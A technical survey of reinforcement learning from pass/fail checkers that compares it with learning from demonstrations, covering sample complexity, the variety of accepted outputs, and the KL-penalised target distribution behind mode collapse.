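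Finding every accepted output is the coupon collector's problem. With six equally likely solutions, it takes an average of 6 × 2.45 = 14.7 draws if every draw passes (p = 1), and 147 if one in ten passes (p = 0.1). Finding all 32 lists of return values that pass the divisor task would take an average of 130 draws if every output passed and all 32 lists were equally likely.

Finding all the solutions takes much longer when their probabilities are unequal. Suppose one of six solutions has probability 0.9 and the other five have 0.02 each, so every draw is still correct (p = 1). The common solution almost always appears within the first two draws. The first rare one takes 1/0.1 = 10 draws on average, and the next four take 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50. The total is about 114 draws, nearly eight times the figure for equal probabilities.

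When collecting every solution, the wait for the last one is usually the longest. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) applies this collection problem to the possible next tokens in training text and gives a lower bound of 1/p_min on the expected number of draws, where p_min is the probability of the rarest item. For arbitrary probabilities, the exact expected number of draws to get one copy of each solution is the sum, over every non-empty set S of solutions, of 1 divided by the total probability of S, with a plus sign if S has an odd number of members and a minus sign if even. *Analyzing Collection Strategies* (2026) studies a general version of the problem in which the collector wants several copies of only some of the items.

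### Distinct@k and the solutions that a group misses

A trainer with k draws can ask how many distinct solutions to expect. Let q_c be the share of the accepted probability that belongs to solution c. A single draw produces c with probability p·q_c, and at least one of k draws does so with probability 1 − (1 − p·q_c)^k. Adding over the solutions gives the measure that d'Aliberti and colleagues call distinct@k:

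distinct@k = sum over c of [1 − (1 − p·q_c)^k]

If every sample is one of the six correct solutions (p = 1), pass@8 is 100% however the probability is divided among them. Distinct@8, the average number of different correct solutions in eight samples, does depend on the division. It is 4.6 if the six are equally likely, and 1.7 if one has 90% of the probability and the other five share the rest equally.

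Distinct@k is an imperfect measure of variety because it also rises with p. A policy with p = 0.2 spread evenly over the six solutions has a distinct@8 of only 1.4. If training moved it to p = 1 with 90% on one solution, distinct@8 would rise even though the accepted outputs had become far less varied. Counting solutions only among accepted outputs can avoid this problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) estimates the number of distinct approaches in 16 correct answers drawn from a pool of up to 64. If n of the M correct answers in the pool use an approach, a random draw of N of them misses it with probability C(M − n, N)/C(M, N). With N = 16, an approach that appears once in 64 answers is missing from 75% of draws, and one that never appeared in the pool is not counted. The comparison also leaves out problems on which any of the models gave fewer than 16 correct answers.

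In training, the important case is a solution that a whole group misses. With m equally likely solutions and a group of G, the probability is

(1 − p/m)^G

With p = 0.5 and a group of eight, a given solution is absent 66% of the time if there are ten solutions and 96% of the time if there are a hundred. Either way, the group contains four accepted outputs on average. The training step does not directly raise the probability of a solution that the group misses, which affects how variety changes over a training run.

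Sampling larger groups of outputs lowers the chance of missing a rare correct solution, but only slowly. A solution with probability 0.02 is absent from 85% of groups of eight and 27% of groups of 64, and a group needs 149 outputs to bring that chance below 5%. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) concludes that covering rare correct outputs by sampling alone would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and suggests different strategies to the model instead.

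d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 outputs per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model. Their Python problems have several hundred distinct solutions on average, but the 512 outputs included only one to four of them. A policy that sampled uniformly from 300 correct solutions would have produced about 246 different ones in the same number of draws.

### Long outputs

If every step of an output has to be right, the success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps with probability 0.37. At 90% per step, the probability is 0.00003, and finding one correct output takes about 38,000 samples on average. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes this as a search barrier for training that rewards only the outcome.

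In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyse the extreme case where only one sequence of H two-way decisions is correct and the policy starts by choosing at random. They prove that learning this sequence from pass/fail reward takes at least on the order of 2^H/H samples. The bound is conservative because the policy in their model doesn't change until its first success, which takes 2^H draws on average, or about a million for H = 20.

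If all paths are equally likely, doubling the number of correct ones halves the average number of draws needed to find one. With a thousand correct paths among 2^30, the average is still about a million draws. It grows exponentially with the number of decisions unless the number of correct paths also grows exponentially, as it does when many decisions can go either way. If ten of 20 two-way decisions don't affect the verdict, 1,024 paths pass and the average falls from about a million draws to 1,024. Free choices of wording therefore make an output longer without increasing the number of draws needed. That number depends on how many decisions have to be right and how likely the model is to get them right.

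Rewarding intermediate steps changes how the number of samples needed grows with H. Liu and colleagues show that about H·log H samples are enough in the same tree if an output earns partial reward for the correct steps before its first error. Half of the first outputs get the first step right, so learning can begin at once. In real mathematics outputs, they found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of failures. They also restarted the model from such correct beginnings on 30 competition problems, and it solved eight that it had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts. However, the restarts allowed more attempts, with 32 continuations for each correct beginning and so up to 1,024 per problem. In practice, the method needs a second model to find the first error, and the one they used placed it too late in 7% of cases.

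A model can also correct errors within an output. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that searches a graph and can backtrack after a wrong turn, so many routes lead to the goal. Pass/fail training teaches it to backtrack efficiently. In a simulation with two size parameters both set to 15, the expected search length settled at 900 steps. The theory predicts that this length grows in proportion to the product of the two parameters.

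*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) examines when a policy can learn the correct steps from a pass/fail check on the final answer alone. In the paper's model, training changes only which of several existing skills the policy applies at each step. Learning depends on the chance of acceptance if the policy picks a given skill at a given step, divided by the chance if it does not. If this ratio exceeds 1 by a fixed margin for every correct choice and is below 1 for every wrong one, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

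That result counts updates rather than draws, because the analysis assumes that sampling continues until the checker accepts some outputs. If each wrong step halves the chance of acceptance and the policy initially picks the right skill half the time, the initial success rate over S steps is 0.75^S. With 20 steps, the first accepted output takes about 315 draws on average, compared with about a million if any wrong step caused rejection. With 100 steps, it takes more than a trillion draws.

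A high success rate does not guarantee fast learning either. In the parity problem, the model must multiply together a hidden subset of d input values, each +1 or −1. Wrong subsets give the right answer half the time, so p starts at about 0.5, and each verdict gives almost a full bit of information about the output as a whole. But it gives almost no information about any one step, because picking correctly at one position raises the chance of acceptance by a factor of only 1 + 1/2^(d−1), and the number of updates needed grows exponentially with d.

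Accepting more outputs can lead training to a worse policy. In another example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" for both prompts and "2, 2" only for prompt 1. Let a be the initial probability of writing 1 at each step. Writing 1 first leads to acceptance with probability a, and writing 2 first with probability (1 − a)/2, so training favours 1 only if a is above 1/3. Below that, the policy converges to "2, 2" and passes half the time. At a = 0.2, accepting "2, 2" raises the initial success rate from 0.04 to 0.36 and cuts the average number of draws needed for one accepted output from 25 to about three, but it also causes training to converge to the worse policy. The policy in this example cannot adapt its digits to the prompt, whereas a language model can, so it could learn to pass every time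 by writing "2, 2" for prompt 1 and "1, 1" for prompt 2.

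## When many answers are correct, does a checker teach more than worked examples?

A worked example gives the learner a correct output from the start, so it doesn't have to wait for a checker to accept one. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce such examples, usually one per prompt. One example contains everything there is to know about a prompt with a single correct answer, but it leaves the other answers unknown when there are several. A learner with a checker can test any answer.

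Hanneke and colleagues work out what this difference costs. In their setting there are k possible answers, and at most ℓ of them are correct for any one input. The learner starts with a class of candidate rules, each of which assigns a set of correct answers to every input, and one of the rules is true. After training, the learner gives one answer to each new input, and its error ε is the probability that this answer is outside the true set. In training it sees random inputs with one of three kinds of feedback:

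- the full set of correct answers
- a yes or no on one answer that the learner proposes, which is what a checker provides
- a demonstration, meaning one correct answer

The demonstrator can pick among the correct answers in any way, and may never show some of them. A class counts as learnable if, for any desired error and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough, whichever rule is true and whatever the demonstrator does.

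### One check against any number of demonstrations

Suppose the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. Under every candidate rule except one, each input has two correct answers, which are 1 and either 2 or 3, depending on the input. Under the remaining rule, the correct answers are always 2 and 3.

A learner with a checker proposes 1 on a single input. If the checker accepts it, the learner answers 1 from then on, and otherwise it answers 2. In both cases, all its later answers are correct. Seeing the full set of correct answers for one input would also tell the learner which answer to give.

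Suppose a demonstrator never shows 1. Under an ordinary rule, this demonstrator must show whichever of 2 and 3 is correct for the input. The same demonstrations are correct under the exceptional rule, so the learner can't tell from them which kind of rule is true. Let the exceptional rule be true with probability 1/3, and let a fair coin flip select 2 or 3 for each input. On a new input, answer 1 is wrong with probability 1/3. Answer 2 is wrong if the rule is ordinary and the coin flip selected 3, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and answer 3 is wrong with the same probability. The error on new inputs therefore stays at 1/3 after any number of demonstrations.

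This depends on a demonstrator who avoids answer 1. Under an ordinary rule, a demonstrator who chose between the correct answers at random with equal probability would show answer 1 half the time, and would leave it out of all ten demonstrations only about one time in a thousand. The theory requires success with every demonstrator, so its conclusions are more pessimistic than a typical dataset warrants.

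A demonstrator who chooses evenly among the correct answers can still mislead a learner if the set of correct answers varies between occurrences of the same input. Suppose the set is {1, 2} two-thirds of the time and {3} otherwise. The demonstrator shows each answer a third of the time, although 1 and 2 are each correct twice as often as 3. The demonstrations would look the same if the set were {1, 3} or {2, 3} two-thirds of the time and contained only the remaining answer otherwise. For a case of this kind, Hanneke and colleagues prove that every learner can end up with an error at least 1/9 above that of the best candidate rule. A checker avoids this problem because it accepts each answer as often as that answer is correct.

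### The cost of a small error

With finitely many possible answers, the same classes are learnable from full sets and from checker verdicts. To learn from demonstrations, the learner must also be able to learn the stricter rules formed by combining up to ℓ + 1 candidate rules, where each combined rule accepts only the answers that all its members accept. This is because a demonstrator can give only those shared answers, and the learner then cannot tell which member is the true rule. In the three-answer example, an ordinary rule and the exceptional one share exactly one answer per input. A separate coin toss determines that answer for each input, so no learner can learn which answers are shared.

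The table below shows how the number of examples needed to learn a learnable class depends on the feedback. It omits logarithmic factors and constants that depend on ℓ. The dimension d measures the size of the class by the number of inputs on which the class can freely combine conflicting sets of answers, and d′ is the same measure for the groups.

| Feedback | Examples that are enough for error ε |
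|---|---|
| Full set of correct answers | d/ε |
| Checker's verdict on one proposal | k · d/ε |
| One demonstrated answer | d′/ε^ℓ |

Hanneke and colleagues also prove that the exponent ℓ is unavoidable for some classes. With ℓ = 3, cutting the error by a factor of ten can take a thousand times as many demonstrations, but only ten times as many full sets or verdicts.

Their construction is easiest to follow with ℓ = 2. Let the inputs be the 10,000 cells of a 100 × 100 grid, and let the possible answers be 1 and 2. A coin toss for each cell picks its preferred answer, which is always correct. The other answer is usually correct too, but in one column 1 is wrong unless it is preferred, and in one row 2 is wrong unless it is preferred. The learner does not know which column or which row.

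A demonstrator who always shows the preferred answer reveals nothing about them. On a cell the learner has not seen, each answer is wrong with probability 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.5%. The learner can lower its average error only by seeing more of the grid. Halving the error to 0.25% requires seeing half the cells, which takes about 6,900 random demonstrations.

A learner with a checker can propose 1 on every input until the checker rejects it. The rejection identifies the special column and takes about 200 checks on average. The learner then answers 2 in that column and 1 everywhere else. It can be wrong only in the cell where the special column and row cross, so its error is at most 0.01%. On a grid with sides of length n, getting the error well below 1/(2n) takes on the order of n² demonstrations but only n checks.

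An untrained learner that answers 1 everywhere is already right in 99.5% of cells, so the thousands of demonstrations improve accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point. The exponent describes the worst class of a given dimension, and Hanneke and colleagues note that other classes with the same dimension need only about 1/ε demonstrations. For ordinary text, where a prompt can have millions of correct outputs, a bound with ℓ in the exponent is useless as a forecast, because supervised fine-tuning plainly needs far fewer examples.

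The exponent comes from how often the remaining rules share an answer. After m demonstrations, the learner can ensure that any ℓ + 1 of the rules it still considers possible have an answer in common on all but about 1/m of inputs. But its answer must be correct under the true rule, which could be any of the remaining rules. If even the best answer is wrong under a share ν of them, then ℓ + 1 rules drawn at random have no answer in common with probability at least ν^ℓ. The demonstrations therefore reduce ν^ℓ to about 1/m, and so reduce ν to about 1/m^(1/ℓ).

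### The number of possible answers

The factor k in the checker's row matters little when there are two or three possible answers, but it is enormous for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different 20-token outputs.

The factor arises because the checker-based learner in the proof proposes answers uniformly at random, so it tests any particular answer with probability 1/k. Choosing proposals more cleverly helps in some classes, as in the grid, but not in all. For example, suppose the same single answer is correct for every input, and each of the k answers is equally likely to be the correct one. One demonstration reveals it, while a learner with a checker needs about k/2 proposals on average.

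In RLVR, the base model has to make up for this, because the wait for a first success depends on the model's success rate, not on k. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, on some problems, an algorithm must either check at least an eighth of all possible responses or sample from its base model enough times to reach the good ones. The base model learned to propose plausible outputs by imitating text, so comparing checkers with examples is partly comparing two ways of using examples.

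Hanneke and colleagues also put no limit on the learner's computation and count only the examples. In the divisor task, anyone who can read the checker knows which outputs are correct, so a learner with unlimited computing power would need no examples. On such a task, RLVR adds practice at finding an answer quickly. On a mathematics problem, the checker contains the reference answer, which the model does not have for a new problem, so the number of examples matters independently of computing power.

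### Why maximum likelihood can fail

Supervised fine-tuning uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy from a given family that assigns the demonstrations the highest probability. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even on problems that another learner solves easily. That learner is given a finite class R of possible checkers, which includes the true one, and demonstrations that are always correct.

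Maximum likelihood training on correct demonstrations can fail even with one prompt and two possible checkers. Suppose the true checker accepts 101 of 200 possible answers, the other checker accepts 100, and only one answer is on both lists. The demonstrator always gives that answer. The learner chooses between two policies, each of which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that one of the checkers accepts. After m demonstrations, the policy for the true checker has likelihood (1/101)^m, and the other policy has likelihood (1/100)^m. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the wrong policy, which passes 1% of the time, and more demonstrations only increase the likelihood ratio in its favor. With longer lists that still share only one answer, the success rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

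A language model is more flexible than this and could put all its probability on the demonstrated answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore also consider the family of all policies that are fully correct under at least one of the possible checkers. Suppose there are many prompts, two answers, 0 and 1, and two possible checkers. The true checker accepts only 0, the other accepts both, and every demonstration answers 0. A policy that answers 0 on the training prompts and 1 on every other prompt fits the demonstrations perfectly, and it belongs to the family because the second checker accepts all its answers. Maximizing likelihood could therefore select this policy, even though it fails on almost every new prompt.

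The theorem shows only that some policy with the highest likelihood fails. The policy that always answers 0 fits the demonstrations equally well, and a neural network trained only on zeros would very probably keep answering 0. Still, the example shows that maximising likelihood does not guarantee success on new prompts, and that any such success comes from how the network generalises.

Maximum likelihood has a good guarantee when the family of policies is small and includes the demonstrator. With |Π| policies and an optimal demonstrator, its expected reward is at most 6·ln(2|Π|/δ)/m below the demonstrator's, with probability 1 − δ. Whether to trust it therefore depends on whether it is easier to describe how the demonstrator writes or what makes an answer correct. Joshi and colleagues think correctness is easier to describe, because correct solutions can be written in many ways. They also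 prove that, when the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a small class of checkers is strictly weaker than assuming a small family of policies.

### Learning through the possible checkers

Their alternative learner gives every possible checker a weight of 1 and then repeats these steps:

1. On a new prompt, give the answer for which the checkers that accept it have the greatest total weight.
2. Look at the demonstration, and set the weight of every checker that rejects it to zero.
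3. Double the weight of every checker that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, or 19 for a class of a million checkers, even though it never finds out whether its own answer was correct. Each checker starts with a weight of 1, and the learner chooses the answer with the most weight behind it. Checkers that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's answer then double in weight, while those that accept the learner's answer but reject the demonstration drop to zero. The doubling adds no more weight than the second group loses, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration. The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true checker always accepts the demonstration, so its weight never falls, and it doubles at each mistake. After M mistakes its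 weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|. Without the doubling step, the bound is |R| − 1 mistakes, and in some classes the number of mistakes does grow in proportion to |R|.

About log|R|/ε demonstrations are enough for randomly drawn prompts, however many answers are correct. This is consistent with the result of Hanneke and colleagues because their hard classes are infinite. Even the finite 100 × 100 grid has 2^10,000 ways to assign the preferred answers and 10,000 ways to choose the special column and row. log₂|R| is therefore about 10,013, and the bound allows thousands of mistakes.

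The result concerns the number of examples the method needs, and the method itself would be hard to run. If the checker is a neural network with N 32-bit parameters, there are up to 2^(32N) possible checkers, and the learner needs a weight for each. It must also search all possible answers for the one with the most support.

The learner can answer well without identifying the true checker, and learning the checker is harder. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn a program that judges step-by-step solutions and, on most problems, accepts no faulty ones. If the program comes from a finite class H, learning it takes on the order of log|H| problems when the learner sees all the reference solutions to each. It takes on the order of |H| problems when the learner sees one random correct solution to each and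 the program must accept most of the other correct solutions. Correct solutions alone never show what to reject, so the safe course is to accept a solution only if every candidate program not yet ruled out would accept it.

When demonstrators make mistakes, the number of demonstrations required by Joshi and colleagues' guarantee rises from about log|R|/ε to log|R|/ε² in the worst case. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that letting the learner give two answers and counting only the better one restores the 1/ε dependence, whatever the demonstrator's quality. Allowing more answers brings a further, smaller gain. With an optimal demonstrator, giving eight answers per prompt lowers the mistake bound for a million checkers from 19 to 6.

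### Correct solutions of different lengths

Imitation is also difficult when every demonstration is correct but some are much longer than others. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) give the model a budget of H tokens and award one point for each token from the moment it reaches the solution. With a budget of 1,000, a correct solution at token 200 earns about 800 points, while one at token 900 earns about 100.

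The imitating learner receives n correct outputs from an expert close to the base model. Such an expert is often built by sampling from the base model and keeping the correct outputs. The learner is trained on quick and slow solutions together, without scores, to reproduce the mixture. Many slightly different experts could have produced the same n outputs. If choosing one token over another leads to a much quicker solution, a small error in the estimated probabilities greatly reduces the reward.

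Setlur and colleagues measure this sensitivity by σ². At each token, they take the variance, over the possible next tokens, of the reward the expert would go on to earn, then add up these variances over the whole output. They prove that, for some experts, any imitating learner falls short by on the order of σ/√n. Since σ can be proportional to H, the shortfall can reach H/√n. A simple learner that instead uses n checked samples from the base model falls short by at most about H/(c·n), where c depends on the base model. If H and n are both 10,000, the two expressions are 100 and 1, ignoring constants, logarithms and c.

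Differences in style count here only if they affect the reward. Two phrasings of the same length that are equally likely to lead to the solution add nothing to σ. If the reward were 1 for any correct output, an expert that was always correct would have σ = 0, and the lower bound would vanish. The theorem is thus mainly about wasted tokens. Setlur and colleagues argue that as the budget grows, this waste also prevents some problems from being solved, because the best policy near the base model can then keep improving only by solving new problems.

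The checker-based learner needs a base model that, on every problem, has a probability of at least c of producing an output whose reward beats the model's own average by a set margin. The margin grows with σ and with the distance the expert may move from the base model. The authors call this condition anti-concentration. On a problem that the base model solves only occasionally, an output with above-average reward must be correct, so c cannot exceed the success rate there. The bound is a hundred times larger at c = 0.01 than at c = 1, which is another form of the dependence on p.

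On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, about a quarter of a Llama model's correct outputs cleared the margin, so c is roughly a quarter of the success rate. This estimate averages σ over groups of problems, but the theorem applies only if the condition holds for every problem.

### What the experiments compared

The cleanest test used an artificial task in which an output is correct if it contains, at any position, a hidden five-token sequence set by the prompt. Setlur and colleagues tuned GPT-2 XL to produce outputs with a chosen amount of variety. They then either fine-tuned it on its own correct outputs or applied reinforcement learning, using a second network trained to predict the reward. With 1,024 prompts, the fine-tuned model fell further behind the expert as the token budget grew. Reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the budget was much larger, when the reward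 predictor probably became less accurate. When the base model's outputs varied little, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning, again mainly because of the predictor's errors. An exact checker, as in RLVR, would not have those errors.

The mathematics experiments are further from RLVR. The imitating models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, learned from outputs that contained a random number of wrong solutions followed by a correct one. They were compared with best-of-N, in which the unchanged base model wrote several solutions and a network trained on correctness labels picked one. Best-of-N needed an eighth of the tokens at test time for the same performance, and about a sixth of the training data. It also outperformed s1, a model trained to imitate reasoning from Google's Gemini, at equal test-time compute. But best-of-N applies its learned judge at test time and never trains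 the policy, and the combined examples taught the imitating models to write wrong attempts first. The comparison shows that some signal of correctness is valuable, but it is weaker evidence on whether training on a checker beats training on good examples.

With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the imitating model did better than best-of-N on the MATH problems where the base model's solutions varied least, but worse on those where they varied most. High-variability problems were more common, which helps to explain why best-of-N did better overall.

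## Which of the accepted outputs does the training objective prefer?

Expected reward is the sum of the accepted outputs' probabilities, so moving probability from one accepted output to another leaves it unchanged. On the divisor task, a policy that always writes the same correct function has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all 32 lists of return values. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states as a theorem that every policy that writes only accepted outputs maximises expected reward. Below the maximum, any two policies with the same success rate also have the same expected reward.

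Most changes of algorithm do not break the tie between policies with equal success rates, because GRPO, MaxRL and pass@k training all aim to maximise quantities that depend only on the success rate p. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also notes that RLVR methods with different clipping, penalties and normalisation all use the same signal, whether the output was correct. Of these additions, only the penalty for moving away from the base model can break the tie.

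### The optimum with a penalty

Let a(y) be the base model's probability of output y, and let p₀ be the base model's success rate. For one prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = p − β · KL(π ‖ a)

To find its maximum, define a new distribution g by multiplying each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total Z, so that the results sum to one:

g(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives log a(y) = log g(y) − r(y)/β + log Z. Substituting this into the divergence turns the objective into

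J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ g)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals g and negative otherwise, so g is the only optimum. Maximising the penalised reward therefore moves the policy as close as possible to g, which is fixed. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as an update on evidence, with the base model as the prior.

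With a pass/fail reward, the target distribution multiplies every accepted output's base probability by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z, which is greater than 1, and every rejected output's by 1/Z, which is less than 1. Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs that have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The checker accepts the first three, so the base success rate p₀ is 0.5. At β = 1, the target probabilities are 0.15, 0.32, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.13, and the success rate is 0.73. The second output is still 2.2 times as likely as the first.

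As β shrinks, the rejected outputs lose their remaining probability and the target approaches (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). This is the filtered model, the base model conditioned on acceptance:

filtered model(y) = a(y)/p₀ for accepted outputs, and 0 for the rest

Anyone with the base model and the checker can already sample from the filtered model by drawing outputs until one passes, which takes 1/p₀ draws on average, where p₀ is the base model's probability of passing. When β is exactly 0, there is no penalty, and all policies whose outputs always pass again score equally. For any β above 0, there is a single optimum, which is close to the filtered model when β is small.

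### What a value of β asks for

The target multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^(1/β). With logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), this gives Dymetman's formula for the target success rate:

logit(target success rate) = logit(p₀) + 1/β

The same β therefore asks for different success rates from different base models, and on different prompts.

| Base success rate, p₀ | β for a 90% target | Target at β = 0.1 |
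|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 99.96% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 99.995% |
| 0.9 | no reward needed | 99.9995% |

Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from that rate and an estimate of p₀, because a target of 90% of outputs passing means the same thing for every model.

The β values used in practice are far below those in the second column. At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the target success rate exceeds one half on any prompt that the base model solves more than about once in 70 billion attempts. Training would not sample an accepted output at that rate, so the formula gives the objective's maximum but does not show whether training can reach it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

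The divergence from the base model at a target success rate μ is

μ · log(μ/p₀) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − p₀))

At μ = 1, or full success, this is −log p₀, which depends on the total probability of the accepted outputs and not on how many there are. In the 1,000-output example, ten accepted outputs with probability 0.03 each and 300 with probability 0.001 each both give p₀ = 0.3, so −log p₀ is about 1.2 in both cases. Halving p₀ adds log 2, or about 0.7.

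That is the lowest possible cost. For any fully accepted policy q,

KL(q ‖ a) = −log p₀ + KL(q ‖ filtered model)

so the filtered model is the fully accepted policy closest to the base model. Always writing one output y costs −log a(y). In the five-output example, the filtered model costs 0.69, always writing the second output costs 1.51, and always writing the first costs 2.30.

### A weak preference for variety

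The objective multiplies these penalties by β, so its preference for the filtered model is very slight when β is small. At β = 0.001, replacing the filtered model with the second output alone lowers J by 0.0008. At this β, a policy would score higher if it gave up all its variety to gain a tenth of a percentage point in success.

Dymetman compares four policies for the five outputs. The divergences and scores below follow from his probabilities.

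| Policy | Success rate | Divergence from base | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1 | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.9993 |
| First output only | 1 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.9977 |
| Filtered model with 7% of its probability moved to rejected outputs | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.9296 |
| 88% on the third output, 10% on the other two accepted ones | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.9788 |

The filtered model ranks first in both columns. If the policy cannot represent it, the best of the other three depends on β. At β = 0.1, it is the policy that keeps the base model's proportions and makes some errors. At β = 0.001, that policy ranks last, and the best is the one that produces only the first output. The two imperfect policies in the last rows swap ranks at β ≈ 0.064.

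### When the model cannot represent the filtered model

Dymetman argues that a language model can often produce one accepted output more easily than it can match the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to accepted outputs. A model can write one memorised output by making the right token likely at each step. To match the filtered model, it must multiply the base model's probability for each possible next token by the chance that the base model would reach an accepted output after that token, then rescale. It therefore has to predict, from a partial solution, how often the base model would succeed. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some simple checkers, no standard model that writes token by token can match the filtered model.

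Dymetman's second example shows the effect with 27 outputs, all the sequences of three tokens chosen from 0, 1 and 2. The checker accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match. The base model conditions on all earlier tokens and passes about 35% of the time. The policy in training conditions only on the previous token, so it chooses the third token without access to the first. Dymetman computed every gradient exactly, without sampling, and trained from the base model at several values of β.

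| β | Where the trained policy puts its probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 0.1 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% on 000 |

At β = 0.2, three of the nine accepted sequences have 97% of the probability. The filtered model gives the other six about 49%. Success also rose and variety collapsed with eight other randomly generated base models.

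The restriction on the policy accounts for only part of this loss. The policy chooses the last token from the middle one alone, so to pass every time it must pair each middle token with a single outer token, which leaves at most three sequences. But a policy that keeps 000, 111 and 222 in their base proportions also passes every time, and it is closer to the base model than a policy that writes only 000, so its J is higher at every β. The final policy concentrated on one sequence because gradient ascent did not reach this better policy, which the restriction allows.

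Dymetman found a similar failure with an unrestricted policy, which could represent the filtered model. At small β, the policy collapsed when training started from the base model, but much less when training started from the solution for a moderate β. He presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee.

Preserving variety would also have lowered the restricted policy's pass rate. Dymetman computed the restricted policy that minimises KL(filtered model ‖ π), a divergence that heavily penalises leaving out any accepted output. That policy passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. A developer who needs correct sequences would reasonably prefer the three that the policy can produce reliably.

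### Is the target itself too narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the target. Under g, the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs satisfies

log(g(y₁)/g(y₂)) = log(a(y₁)/a(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

When both outputs are accepted, the last term is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model at every β. Suppose the base model writes one correct solution 9% of the time, another 0.09% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The filtered model then gives the two solutions probabilities of 99% and 1%. Lowering β reduces errors but leaves the first solution 100 times as likely as the second.

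Reversing the penalty to β · KL(a ‖ π) also keeps the accepted outputs in their base ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then β·a(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the five-output example at β = 0.1, the target success rate is 95.2%, compared with 99.995% for the usual penalty, and the proportions among the accepted outputs are the same.

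Small differences in reward have the opposite problem, because dividing by β magnifies them. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.01 for some accepted outputs, perhaps for tidy formatting, multiplies their probability relative to the others by about 22,000, compared with the base model. A bonus can also make outputs equally likely. In the five-output example, an extra reward of 0.0008 for the first output would make it as likely as the second. GX-Chen and colleagues build a training method, MARA, on this principle.

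Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, defend the filtered model as a target and attribute the loss of variety to how training approaches it. Training minimises KL(π ‖ g), which heavily penalises probability on outputs that are rare under the target but only lightly penalises omitting some of the common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues reply to this general line of argument that a flexible enough policy reaches the same target with either direction of the divergence, so the direction matters only when the policy is too inflexible to match the target. The two papers agree on the formula for g, so much of their disagreement is about how flexible language models are in practice and whether inheriting the base model's proportions counts as a loss of variety.

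The filtered model multiplies every accepted output's base probability by 1/p₀, which is more than 1, so it makes even the rarest accepted output more likely. This gives a simple test for one part of the dispute: if any accepted output is less likely under the trained policy than under the base model, the policy does not match the filtered model.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw both effects when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The target explains why 1 stays ahead, but it keeps 2 at its original share of the correct answers, so it doesn't explain why 2 disappears. It also doesn't explain the runs that collapsed to 2, which need an explanation based on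 how training proceeds from one update to the next.

### One output, the filtered model or a uniform spread?

A checker's verdicts don't determine which of the accepted outputs a policy should produce. The main candidates are a single output, the filtered model, and a uniform distribution over the accepted set. The table compares them on Dymetman's five outputs, with the second as the single output.

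| | Second output only | Filtered model | Uniform over the accepted three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divergence from base | 1.51 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Distinct outputs in three samples | 1 | 2.05 | 2.11 |
| Average draws to see all three | never | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Success rate left if the most likely output stops working | 0 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

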